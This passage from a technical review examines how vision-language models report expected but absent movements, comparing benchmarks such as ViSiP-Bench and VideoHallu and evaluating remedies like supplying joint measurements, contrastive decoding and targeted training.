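Ma and colleagues' own benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, avoids a shared list. It has 4,500 still images of rare but possible scenes, each with a four-option question. In one image, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum, and most of the models they tried reported 114, the correct result of the sum. Each model first answers every question without the picture. Questions that it gets right this way drop out. On the rest, Ma and colleagues count how often the model repeats its earlier answer when it has the picture:

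adherence = repeated answers / questions answered wrongly without the picture

GPT-5.5 answered 69.9% of the questions correctly and 30.1% incorrectly. Its adherence was 26.0%, so 87% of its errors matched its own prior, compared with the 33% expected if its errors were random. Adherence alone doesn't show this, because a model that answered every question at random would score 25%. By the formula above, the prior explains errors on about 24% of the questions. Across all 24 models, between 81% and 95% of errors matched the prior.

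This is stronger evidence than PriVE-Bench offers, because each question has three wrong answers and the prior is the model's own. It still includes any preference for a particular option letter, which a tester can remove by shuffling the options between the two runs. It also includes weak priors. In a separate analysis of older benchmarks, Ma and colleagues attributed a right answer to luck if the model gave no option a probability of at least 65% without the picture. A tester without access to probabilities can instead run the model repeatedly without the clip.

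### The rates side by side

A high figure is good in some rows of the table and bad in others. "None" means that guessing has no fixed success rate.

| Study | Task | Models and date | What it counts | Chance | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gera and colleagues | Questions about where a person moves | Gemini-3-Flash, June 2026 | Questions, rescaled for guessing | 0 | 16.3 out of 100 on EMDB (8.5 without video) |
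| Kadambi and colleagues | One person's action shown as dots | Six models, 2025 | Labels and explanations | 33% for labels | 34–41% right |
| Chen and colleagues | Missing sports endings, yes or no | Ten open models, July 2026 | Pairs of answers | 25% | 5.5–29.1% right |
| Chen and colleagues | Missing sports endings, free description | Ten open models, July 2026 | Descriptions | None | 5.7–66.8% include the ending |
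| Lin and colleagues | Captions of movement | Nine models, February 2026 | Errors per caption | None | 1.87–2.71 errors |
| Liu and colleagues | Description of one moving target | GPT-5.2, June 2026 | Annotated facts | None | 37.6% described correctly |
| Monte e Freitas and colleagues | Whether an exercise is correct, from video | Five configurations, April 2026 | Clips, balanced over the classes | 50% | 51.3–57.3% |
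| Guo and colleagues | Rejecting a correction after a video swap | Gemini-3-Flash, June 2026 | Questions | 50% | 38.7% right |
| Gong and colleagues | Questions about long videos | Three open systems, September 2026 | Right answers | None | 42–65% can lack support |
| Li and colleagues | Generated videos that break common sense | 20 models, May 2025 | Questions | None | 13.4–51.4% right |
| Sun and colleagues | Altered still images | Eight models, July 2026 | Answers | Varies with the question | 51.0–68.6% expected but wrong |
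| Ma and colleagues | Still images of rare scenes | 24 models, October 2026 | Questions missed without the picture | 25% | 26.0–72.1% repeat the earlier answer |

The direct counts of errors that match a prior come from still images. On video, models score close to chance even on tasks that aren't designed to prompt an expected answer, such as naming an action from dots. Poor perception of movement could therefore account for a large part of the video figures, and it would be wrong to apply the 81% to 95% from ViSiP-Bench to video. VideoHallu includes one video case where the error can clearly be attributed to a prior. In a generated clip, a feather and a rock fall, and the rock does not land first. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL all answered that it did, and all three gave the same answer when Li and colleagues asked without showing the video.

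### Model size

On average, larger models mostly followed their priors less often than smaller ones in Ma and colleagues' tests. Adherence to priors fell from 51.5% in the 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 to 30.0% in the 38-billion version, and from 63.2% to 37.0% between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL. InternVL3 stopped improving after 38 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues conclude that increasing model size does not reduce reliance on priors, but this fits the results for some question categories better than it fits the overall averages.

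Larger models make fewer errors, but the kind of error barely changes with size. In Qwen2.5-VL, 89% of the smallest model's errors matched its prior, compared with 82% of the largest model's.

On PriVE-Bench, the smaller Gemma 3 model was right on 39.7% of altered pictures and the larger one on 30.5%. The whole difference comes from brain scans in which Sun and colleagues had replaced the tumour region with the same region from another type of scan. Both models average 33% on the other four kinds of picture. The smaller model was right on 66.8% of the altered brain scans but only 31.1% of the unaltered ones, so it probably reported a mismatch too readily.

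Larger models did better on VideoHallu only up to a point, at least among models from 2025. InternVL3 improved from 39.9% at 2 billion parameters to 46.4% at 9 billion, but was no better at 38 billion. Qwen2.5-VL scored 42.9% at 3 billion, 51.0% at 7 billion and 51.4% at 32 billion. On questions about how things move and interact, the two larger Qwen models both scored 42.3%.

### Open and closed models

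On ViSiP-Bench, the three closed models had adherence rates of 26.0% to 30.4%, and the best open model, InternVL3.5-38B, had 30.0%. All the models were given the same questions and scored the same way, but they differ in age, size and training, so these results cannot isolate the effect of being closed. On VideoHallu, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (49.8%) and clearly higher than GPT-4o (45.5%).

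Closed models have a clearer lead on PriVE-Bench, with 46.7% and 46.6% correct on altered pictures against 40.3% for the best open model. However, Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the closed models' yes-or-no and open-ended answers and Qwen3-8B to judge the open models' answers, so part of the gap may come from the difference in judges.

### Reasoning on and off

Ma and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step before answering. Its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 43.1%, and its adherence, the rate of expected errors, rose from 42.7% to 47.7%. Other errors also rose by about three points, so reasoning made this model worse in general as well as more likely to follow its prior.

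Li and colleagues also write that models score higher with short answers than with step-by-step reasoning, but their results are mixed. With reasoning, Video-R1 fell from 50.8% to 48.3%, an earlier version stayed at 50.6%, and VideoChat-R1 rose from 44.2% to 45.3%. On the action-quality study's exercise videos, reasoning changed scores by at most 3.4 points, mostly downwards. The models tested were relatively small or older, and current systems that reason at length may behave differently.

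### Still and moving input

A fair comparison would ask a model the same question about the same moment twice, once with only the decisive frame and once with the clip containing it. The action-quality study used both stills and videos, but they came from different collections, with different exercises and questions. VideoHallu and PriVE-Bench differ from each other in even more ways, so comparing their scores doesn't show whether movement makes it harder for a model to overcome its prior expectations.

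### The newest systems

Recent models score well on general video questions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, reports scores on LVBench, a test of understanding long videos, of 85.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 78.9% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 68.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. These high scores are compatible with the poor results on movement, because the card lists no text-only baseline and most of what matters in a long video differs from details of movement such as a bend at the knee.

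The same is true of Gemini's newer mode, in which the model chooses what to load. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) reports accuracy gains of up to 7% and mentions counting repeated physical movements as a use. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* says the measurements come from one test of complex reasoning and two of long videos. The gain may not carry over to a video of a single squat, because Gong and colleagues found that on a set of shorter videos, a system that chose where to look did no better than one given the whole video. But the mode can also load frames at a higher rate, which could help with fast movements.

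Some current systems do not accept video. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists video as unsupported, and Tom's Guide's *Gemini 3.8 Flash has one major advantage over GPT-6 Astra* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 takes only text and images. Testers have to extract frames from the video for these models.

The conflict-clip tests described here do not include Gemini 4, the GPT-6 series or the Claude Fable 5 series. These models could invent endings much less often than the small open models in MoHallBench, or about as often. The nearest results for the newest models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, come from the judging and coaching tests, which do not measure how often a model reports an expected movement that did not happen.

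## Changing the model or its input, and testing again

Trying to fix the errors also tests what causes them. If a model answers correctly once it is given a joint angle as text, it either lacked that angle or could not use it in visual form. If a small adjustment to how the model chooses a word corrects the answer, the visual evidence had already reached that stage. These conclusions require testing the model before and after the change. Researchers often measure the gain on the same kind of question they used for training.

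### Supplying measurements

Guo and colleagues tried to correct the errors in their test of swapped exercise videos with a procedure called Perceive-Parse-Verify. It leaves the model as it is and adds numbers to the input. For a squat and the correction "Bend your knees more", it works like this:

1. **Perceive.** A program called 4D-Humans reconstructs a three-dimensional skeleton from each video. Software then aligns the two performances in time and trims idle stretches from the start and end.
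2. **Parse.** Gemini-3-Flash gets the description of the exercise and the correction, but not the videos, and writes two queries. One picks the moment to examine, such as the frame in which the pelvis is lowest. The other picks what to measure there, such as the angle at the knee. The options are the angle at a joint, the offset between two joints, the height of the pelvis, and the angle between a limb and a fixed direction such as straight up.
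3. **Verify.** The tested model gets both videos, the correction and the measured values as text (say, 110° for the first person and 85° for the second), and decides whether the correction is right.

The table gives the results without and with the measurements, in percent. The last column is the drop in acceptance after the swap, in percentage points.

| Model | Accepts the right correction | Rejects it after the swap | Share of yes answers | Drop in acceptance |
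|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 91.5 to 81.8 | 38.7 to 83.5 | 76.4 to 49.2 | 30.1 to 65.4 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 90.1 to 87.0 | 38.1 to 79.7 | 76.0 to 53.6 | 28.2 to 66.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 73.1 to 71.8 | 41.3 to 45.2 | 65.9 to 63.3 | 14.4 to 17.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 to 71.8 | 48.4 to 45.5 | 56.4 to 63.1 | 9.6 to 17.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.4 to 99.4 | 1.9 to 0.0 | 98.2 to 99.7 | 0.3 to −0.6 |

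Gemini lost almost ten points on the original order, so part of its earlier 91.5% probably came from its readiness to say yes. Its acceptance of the wrong corrections fell far more, and the gap between the two orders more than doubled, so the numbers did more than make it inclined to say no.

The three small models gained little on this task. Given the measurements, LLaVA-OneVision still answered yes to nearly everything. It can evidently use them, because they raised its accuracy at matching phases of an exercise from 41.5% to 74.4%. The matching task offers a choice of three clips, so a bias towards yes cannot affect the result.

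When Guo and colleagues told Qwen3.5-plus which joints and angles mattered but left out the values, it rejected 35.5% of the wrong corrections, slightly fewer than with no help. Including the values mattered much more than making them precise. Replacing reconstructed skeletons with motion-capture data raised the model's average over the two orders only from 83.3% to 84.8%.

Gemini and Qwen3.5-plus usually rejected sensible-sounding advice when the numbers contradicted it, which suggests that they don't accept such advice regardless of the evidence. It is less clear why the video alone was not enough. The models received four frames per second, so the lowest point of a squat could fall between two frames. A tester could give the model the two decisive frames as pictures, without any numbers. If that worked as well as the measurements, the difficulty would be finding the right moment in the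 video, and if it didn't, the difficulty would be reading the angle.

The numbers may also make the video unnecessary, because once the input contains 110° and 85°, the model can answer the question about the knees by comparing them. Guo and colleagues kept the videos in the input, so testing the model with the numbers but without the videos would show what the videos still contribute. Swapping the two people's numbers would show whether the model detects when a measurement contradicts the clip, which matters because reconstruction sometimes fails.

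The procedure is slow. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, starting the software took about 87 seconds and reconstructing a pair of videos took about 163 seconds, so the benchmark's 553 pairs would take roughly 25 hours. The parser can also select the wrong moment. On motion-capture data, half of its selections were within 0.04 seconds of the annotator's, but about 13% were off by more than 0.48 seconds, enough to put the measurement in a different phase of the squat. Guo and colleagues did not test scenes where objects hide much of the body. A skeleton also can't be used to determine whether a diver has reached the water.

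### Replacing the picture with text or poses

Structured Motion Description uses text instead of images. In *Encoder-Free Human Motion Understanding via Structured Motion Descriptions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the input is the positions of 22 joints over time. Fixed rules convert these positions into 26 joint angles and the path of the pelvis, smooth out small fluctuations, and produce a phrase for each period in which an angle rises, falls, holds or repeats. For a kick, the text describes left hip flexion rising from 3° to 81° in the first 0.9 seconds and falling back to 7° by 2.0 seconds. A full description takes about 4,000 tokens.

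Zhang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from this text. For comparison, they connected the same language model to a learned motion encoder. On BABEL-QA, a set of questions about recorded movements, the text version scored 66.7% and the encoder version 50.1%. On a second set, HuMMan-QA, the text version scored 90.1% and the encoder version 22.0%. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. The encoder was trained on recordings that partly share a source with BABEL-QA but not with HuMMan-QA, which probably explains why the encoder version scored so much lower on HuMMan-QA.

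Movement described in words was thus much easier for the same language model to use than movement encoded in learned vectors. This fits the earlier finding that a model can have a signal for a movement without being able to describe it. But the joint positions came from motion capture and depth cameras, so a tester working with ordinary footage would first have to reconstruct the skeleton, as in Perceive-Parse-Verify. The text also omits objects, which may make sitting down on a chair hard to distinguish from a squat, because both bend the hips and knees in much the same way.

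A pose encoder also produces learned vectors, but they represent the body instead of the whole picture. Markhorst, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Human Motion Understanding with Language Models*, trained one to reconstruct complete three-dimensional poses from two-dimensional or damaged ones. A small network converts each pose into a form the language model accepts, and the model receives the time in seconds alongside it. The model can take up to 800 poses per recording.

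Markhorst and colleagues measured how well the model located movements in a recording, on a scale from 0 to 100, with and without the time of each pose. When they halved the number of poses from 20 to 10 per second, the score barely changed with the times included (97.5 to 96.8), but without them it fell from 78.6 to 29.0. Without the times, a model can't tell whether a movement has fewer poses because it was faster or because it was sampled less often. A tester who changes the frame rate of a video should therefore check whether the model also gets the time of each frame.

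A test on real videos is more relevant to the cause of the errors. The model had to recognise 20 actions after training on one example of each. It scored 66.8% with video, 69.2% with poses and 77.4% with both. Software had detected the poses in the same footage, so the video already contained that information. The ordinary route through the vision encoder must have lost some of it or left it in a form that was hard to use. The test can't separate the effect of the encoder from that of the sampling, because the model received poses at a much higher rate than video frames.

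The exercise-feedback result is weaker than it looks. On METEOR, a word-overlap score with a maximum of 1, the model scored 0.946 with poses, and a video model scored 0.941. A language model given neither poses nor video scored 0.859, so most of the score can be reached without seeing the person. Poses beat video by only 0.005, and METEOR can give a high score to feedback that has the right wording but names the wrong knee.

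The pose model scored 75.8% on BABEL-QA. This is not comparable with the 66.7% from written joint angles, because Markhorst and colleagues had another model judge freely written answers, while Zhang and colleagues used ten fixed options. The questions in both studies are about the actions, directions and body parts in a recording, so the results don't show whether either model would describe an expected movement that never happened.

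### Training on questions about movement

HumanMoveVQA tests whether models can tell where people go and which way they turn. Gera and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 89,818 questions built the same way as the test questions but from other recordings. Training took a day on two H100 processors. The first three rows of the table show chance-normalised scores, and the last two show plain accuracy.

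| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| HumanMoveVQA, EMDB part | 12.8 | 37.9 |
| HumanMoveVQA, RICH part | 11.8 | 47.5 |
| HumanMoveVQA, EgoBody part | 10.6 | 43.7 |
| ActionArt, all questions | 60.9% | 46.6% |
| ActionArt, counting actions | 52.8% | 40.0% |

The gain carries over to footage from other sources. A version trained only on EgoBody scored 33.3 on EMDB, close to the 35.0 of a version trained on EMDB itself. But the trained model did worse on other kinds of question, with lower scores in all eight categories of ActionArt, a benchmark about detailed human actions. Gera and colleagues conclude that following a person's path and following their joints are separate skills. That would explain a lack of improvement, but a loss of 14 points suggests that the training also damaged abilities the model already had.

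The problem is clearest in counting. On EMDB, accuracy on numerical questions rose from 29.1% to 70.0%, while counting on ActionArt got worse. Part of the rise may come from the answer options. Gera and colleagues used wrong counts that were within three of the right one. If they drew them evenly from the three numbers below and the three above, the right count would be the highest or lowest option only 10% of the time. A model that always chose the second-lowest number would then be right 45% of the time without seeing the video, compared with 25% for random guessing.

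An untrained model is unlikely to know this, but a model could learn it from training on thousands of such questions. Some of the gain is probably real, since 70.0% is well above 45%, but only a comparison with a copy trained on the same questions without the videos would show how much.

If most of the gain remains after that comparison, this suggests that the model was receiving useful information about movement but had not learned to express it. The trained model scored lower on EMDB with 64 frames (35.6) than with 32 (37.9). Adding written reasoning to the training answers, with counts and distances worked out in steps, lowered the score to 32.6.

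### Training against likely errors

Lin and colleagues used MoPE, their grammatical analysis of captions, as a reward in training. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on detailed captions of movement. They then had the model write captions, scored these against a reference with MoPE, and trained the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

| Version | Errors per caption, counted by GPT-4.1 | Mo-Hall | MotionBench | FAVOR |
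|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.41 | 0.585 | 46.2% | 40.8% |
| After training on captions | 2.03 | 0.607 | 47.4% | 41.3% |
| After the MoPE reward | 1.92 | 0.619 | 46.6% | 41.0% |

Most of the reduction in errors came from the captions. The reward removed another 0.11 errors per caption, or about 5%. The rise in Mo-Hall adds little evidence, because the reward was designed to increase Mo-Hall. The reward slightly lowered the scores on the two outside benchmarks of detailed motion.

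The reward discourages a model from saying less, since it counts missing actions as well as invented ones. But it compares one text with another and never uses the clip, so a caption that correctly guesses that a man sits down gets the same reward as one based on the frames. If nearly all the men in the training videos do sit down, the reward can strengthen the prior. Conflict clips would have to be common enough in the training set for the reward to discourage guessing.

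*Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents SANTA, a method that uses a model's own likely errors to train it. The model has to caption a video without using the nouns and verbs of the correct caption, their synonyms, or more general words for the same things. At each step it picks the most likely word that remains. If the correct caption says that a man leans on a chair, the forced caption might say that he sits on it. Training then pulls the representation of the video towards the correct caption and away from the forced one. It does the same for individual objects that software tracks through the video, and for actions derived from those tracks.

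This avoids assuming that every model expects the same thing. But the model still has the video as input when it writes the forced caption, so the errors may come from poor perception as well as from the prior. Forcing the captions without the video would isolate the prior. A forced caption can also be true, if the man both leans and sits and the correct caption mentions only the leaning. Training would then push the model away from something the clip shows.

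Chang and colleagues report fewer invented objects and actions than with earlier methods, and they tested more broadly than the studies above. They trained on 42,715 videos from one collection, MiraData, and tested on other videos from it, on captions from other collections, and on multiple-choice questions. They also measured how much of the correct caption the model's caption covered, because a model can invent less by saying less. Their measure of invented actions has a weakness when applied to movement. It gives partial credit when two words have similar learned vectors, and opposites such as "sit" and "stand" often do because people use them in similar sentences.

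### Separating the scene from the movement

Bae and colleagues changed the structure of the model instead of only its training data. They suspected that models confuse actions with scenes because the language model mixes information about the two. Their model, MASH-VLM, receives one set of vectors averaged over time, which preserves the layout of the picture, and another averaged over the picture, which preserves the order of the frames. The second set includes the differences between neighbouring frames.

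Inside the language model, a mask stops the two sets from exchanging information directly, but the words of the question can draw on both. Bae and colleagues also changed how the model encodes position, because a word may give more weight to whichever set is closer to it in the input. Half of the position code now places both sets equally far from the words.

If mixing were the main cause, separation should produce a large gain on actions in unusual places. In the conflict-clip test, however, MASH-VLM scored lower on these actions than the best earlier model. The scene can still influence the answer through the words, which have access to both sets. Averaging across each whole frame also suits large movements better than small ones, such as a knee bend, which change only a small part of the frame. A fairer test of the explanation would compare two copies of one model, trained on the same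 data, one with the mask and one without.

### Subtracting the answer to a spoiled input

Contrastive decoding needs no training. The model runs twice for every word, once with the real input v and once with a spoiled version v′, such as a picture covered in noise. Words that remain likely with the spoiled input probably come from the prior, so the method lowers their scores:

score(y) = (1 + λ) log P(y | v, q) − λ log P(y | v′, q)

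The number λ sets the strength of the correction. If v′ contains no video, the formula adds λ times the difference log P(y | v, q) − log P(y | q), which is the clip's contribution to the answer.

Suppose a clip shows a man leaning on a chair. Given the clip, a model assigns "sits" a probability of 0.50 and "leans" 0.40. Given the spoiled clip, it assigns them 0.80 and 0.10. For λ = 1, the corrected weights are 0.50² / 0.80 = 0.31 and 0.40² / 0.10 = 1.60, so the model now outputs "leans".

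A strong correction can also promote absurd words because their probability rose from, say, one in a million to one in a thousand. The method therefore usually discards words whose probability with the real input is too far below the top word's. With a cut-off at 40% of the top probability, "leans" is kept in this example. But if the model gives "sits" 0.88 with the clip, the cut-off is 0.35 and every other answer falls below it. Contrastive decoding can therefore correct an error only when the right answer's probability is already close enough to the top word's. When it succeeds, the visual evidence had reached the output but the prior was outweighing it.

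*Contrast Where It Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more selective method than spoiling the whole picture. It uses a few of the model's attention heads, components that each compute their own attention weights, to locate the part of the picture relevant to the question. It then blanks out only that part in the second copy and directs the model's attention to the same place in both copies. If the two runs give clearly different predictions, the method subtracts one set from the other, as above, and if they largely agree, it adds them.

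They tested the method on descriptions of 500 still images. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5, an older model, with a limit of 128 tokens.

| Method | Descriptions with an invented object | Objects mentioned, of those present | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 53.0% | 71.1% | 97.6 |
| Contrast with a noisy picture | 58.8% | 75.9% | 97.7 |
| Contrast guided by evidence | 48.4% | 78.6% | 100.8 |

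The noisy picture made this model worse. The guided version reduced inventions without shortening the descriptions or leaving out more objects. It also reduced them in five newer models, though by very different amounts. The rate fell from 31.2% to 26.2% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only from 31.8% to 31.2% in InternVL3-9B.

Li and colleagues also found that some errors come from something in the picture, not from ignoring it. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered yes to 453 of 1,500 questions about absent objects. In 136 of these cases, the researchers covered the object most likely to have misled the model, such as a motorcycle when the question was about a bicycle. This corrected 23.5% of the errors, while covering an equally large area elsewhere corrected 2.2%. In a video, the misleading detail could be a second person who sits down while the man being asked about remains standing. Subtracting a run without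 video might not help in that case, because the clip itself makes the wrong answer more likely.

These results are for objects in still images, and applying the method to movement would require a different spoiled input. Blanking out the person removes the body as well as its movement. Repeating a single frame for the length of the clip may work better, because it keeps the man, the chair and the room. The subtraction would then favour words that depend on the change between frames. The choice of frame would matter, since a frame of the man already seated would reveal the answer.

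### Retesting after a change

The tester should repeat the text-only baseline with the changed model, because it may have learned patterns in the questions during training. If the change adds something to the input, such as measurements, the tester should run the new input with and without the video. The frames, their times and the wording should otherwise stay the same as in the first test.

A decrease in invented movements means little until the tester has also run clips in which the expected action occurs. In a hypothetical test, a model describes clips of complete dives and clips that end before the diver reaches the water.

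| Version | Mentions the water entry in complete dives | Mentions it in cut dives |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 90% | 57% |
| Leaves out two endings in three, at random | 30% | 19% |
| Better grounded | 88% | 20% |

Testing only the cut dives would make the two changed versions look about equally good. For yes-or-no questions, the same comparison reveals when a model has only learned to say no, because its balanced accuracy barely changes. Asking the opposite question checks whether the model has only learned to reject one familiar wording.

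Free-form descriptions also need a count of the annotated facts they cover. A description can leave out movement without getting shorter, for example if the model replaces "raises the left arm" with a longer sentence about the lighting. That would raise precision but lower recall.

Both versions answer questions about the same clips, so the tester can count the answers that change. Suppose a remedy corrects 30 answers out of 200 and spoils 18 that were right. The net gain is 12 answers, or six percentage points. If the change had no real effect, corrections and new errors would be equally likely, and the difference between them would typically be about √(30 + 18), or 7. A gain of 12 is less than twice that, so it could be chance. If there are several questions per clip, the tester should compare clips instead of individual answers.

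The final check should use clips that played no part in choosing the remedy. A tester who tried five values of λ on the same 200 clips and kept the best has partly fitted the method to those clips. The check should also include other movements, differently worded questions, and an ordinary test unrelated to the remedy, since ActionArt was the test that revealed what the HumanMoveVQA training had made worse.
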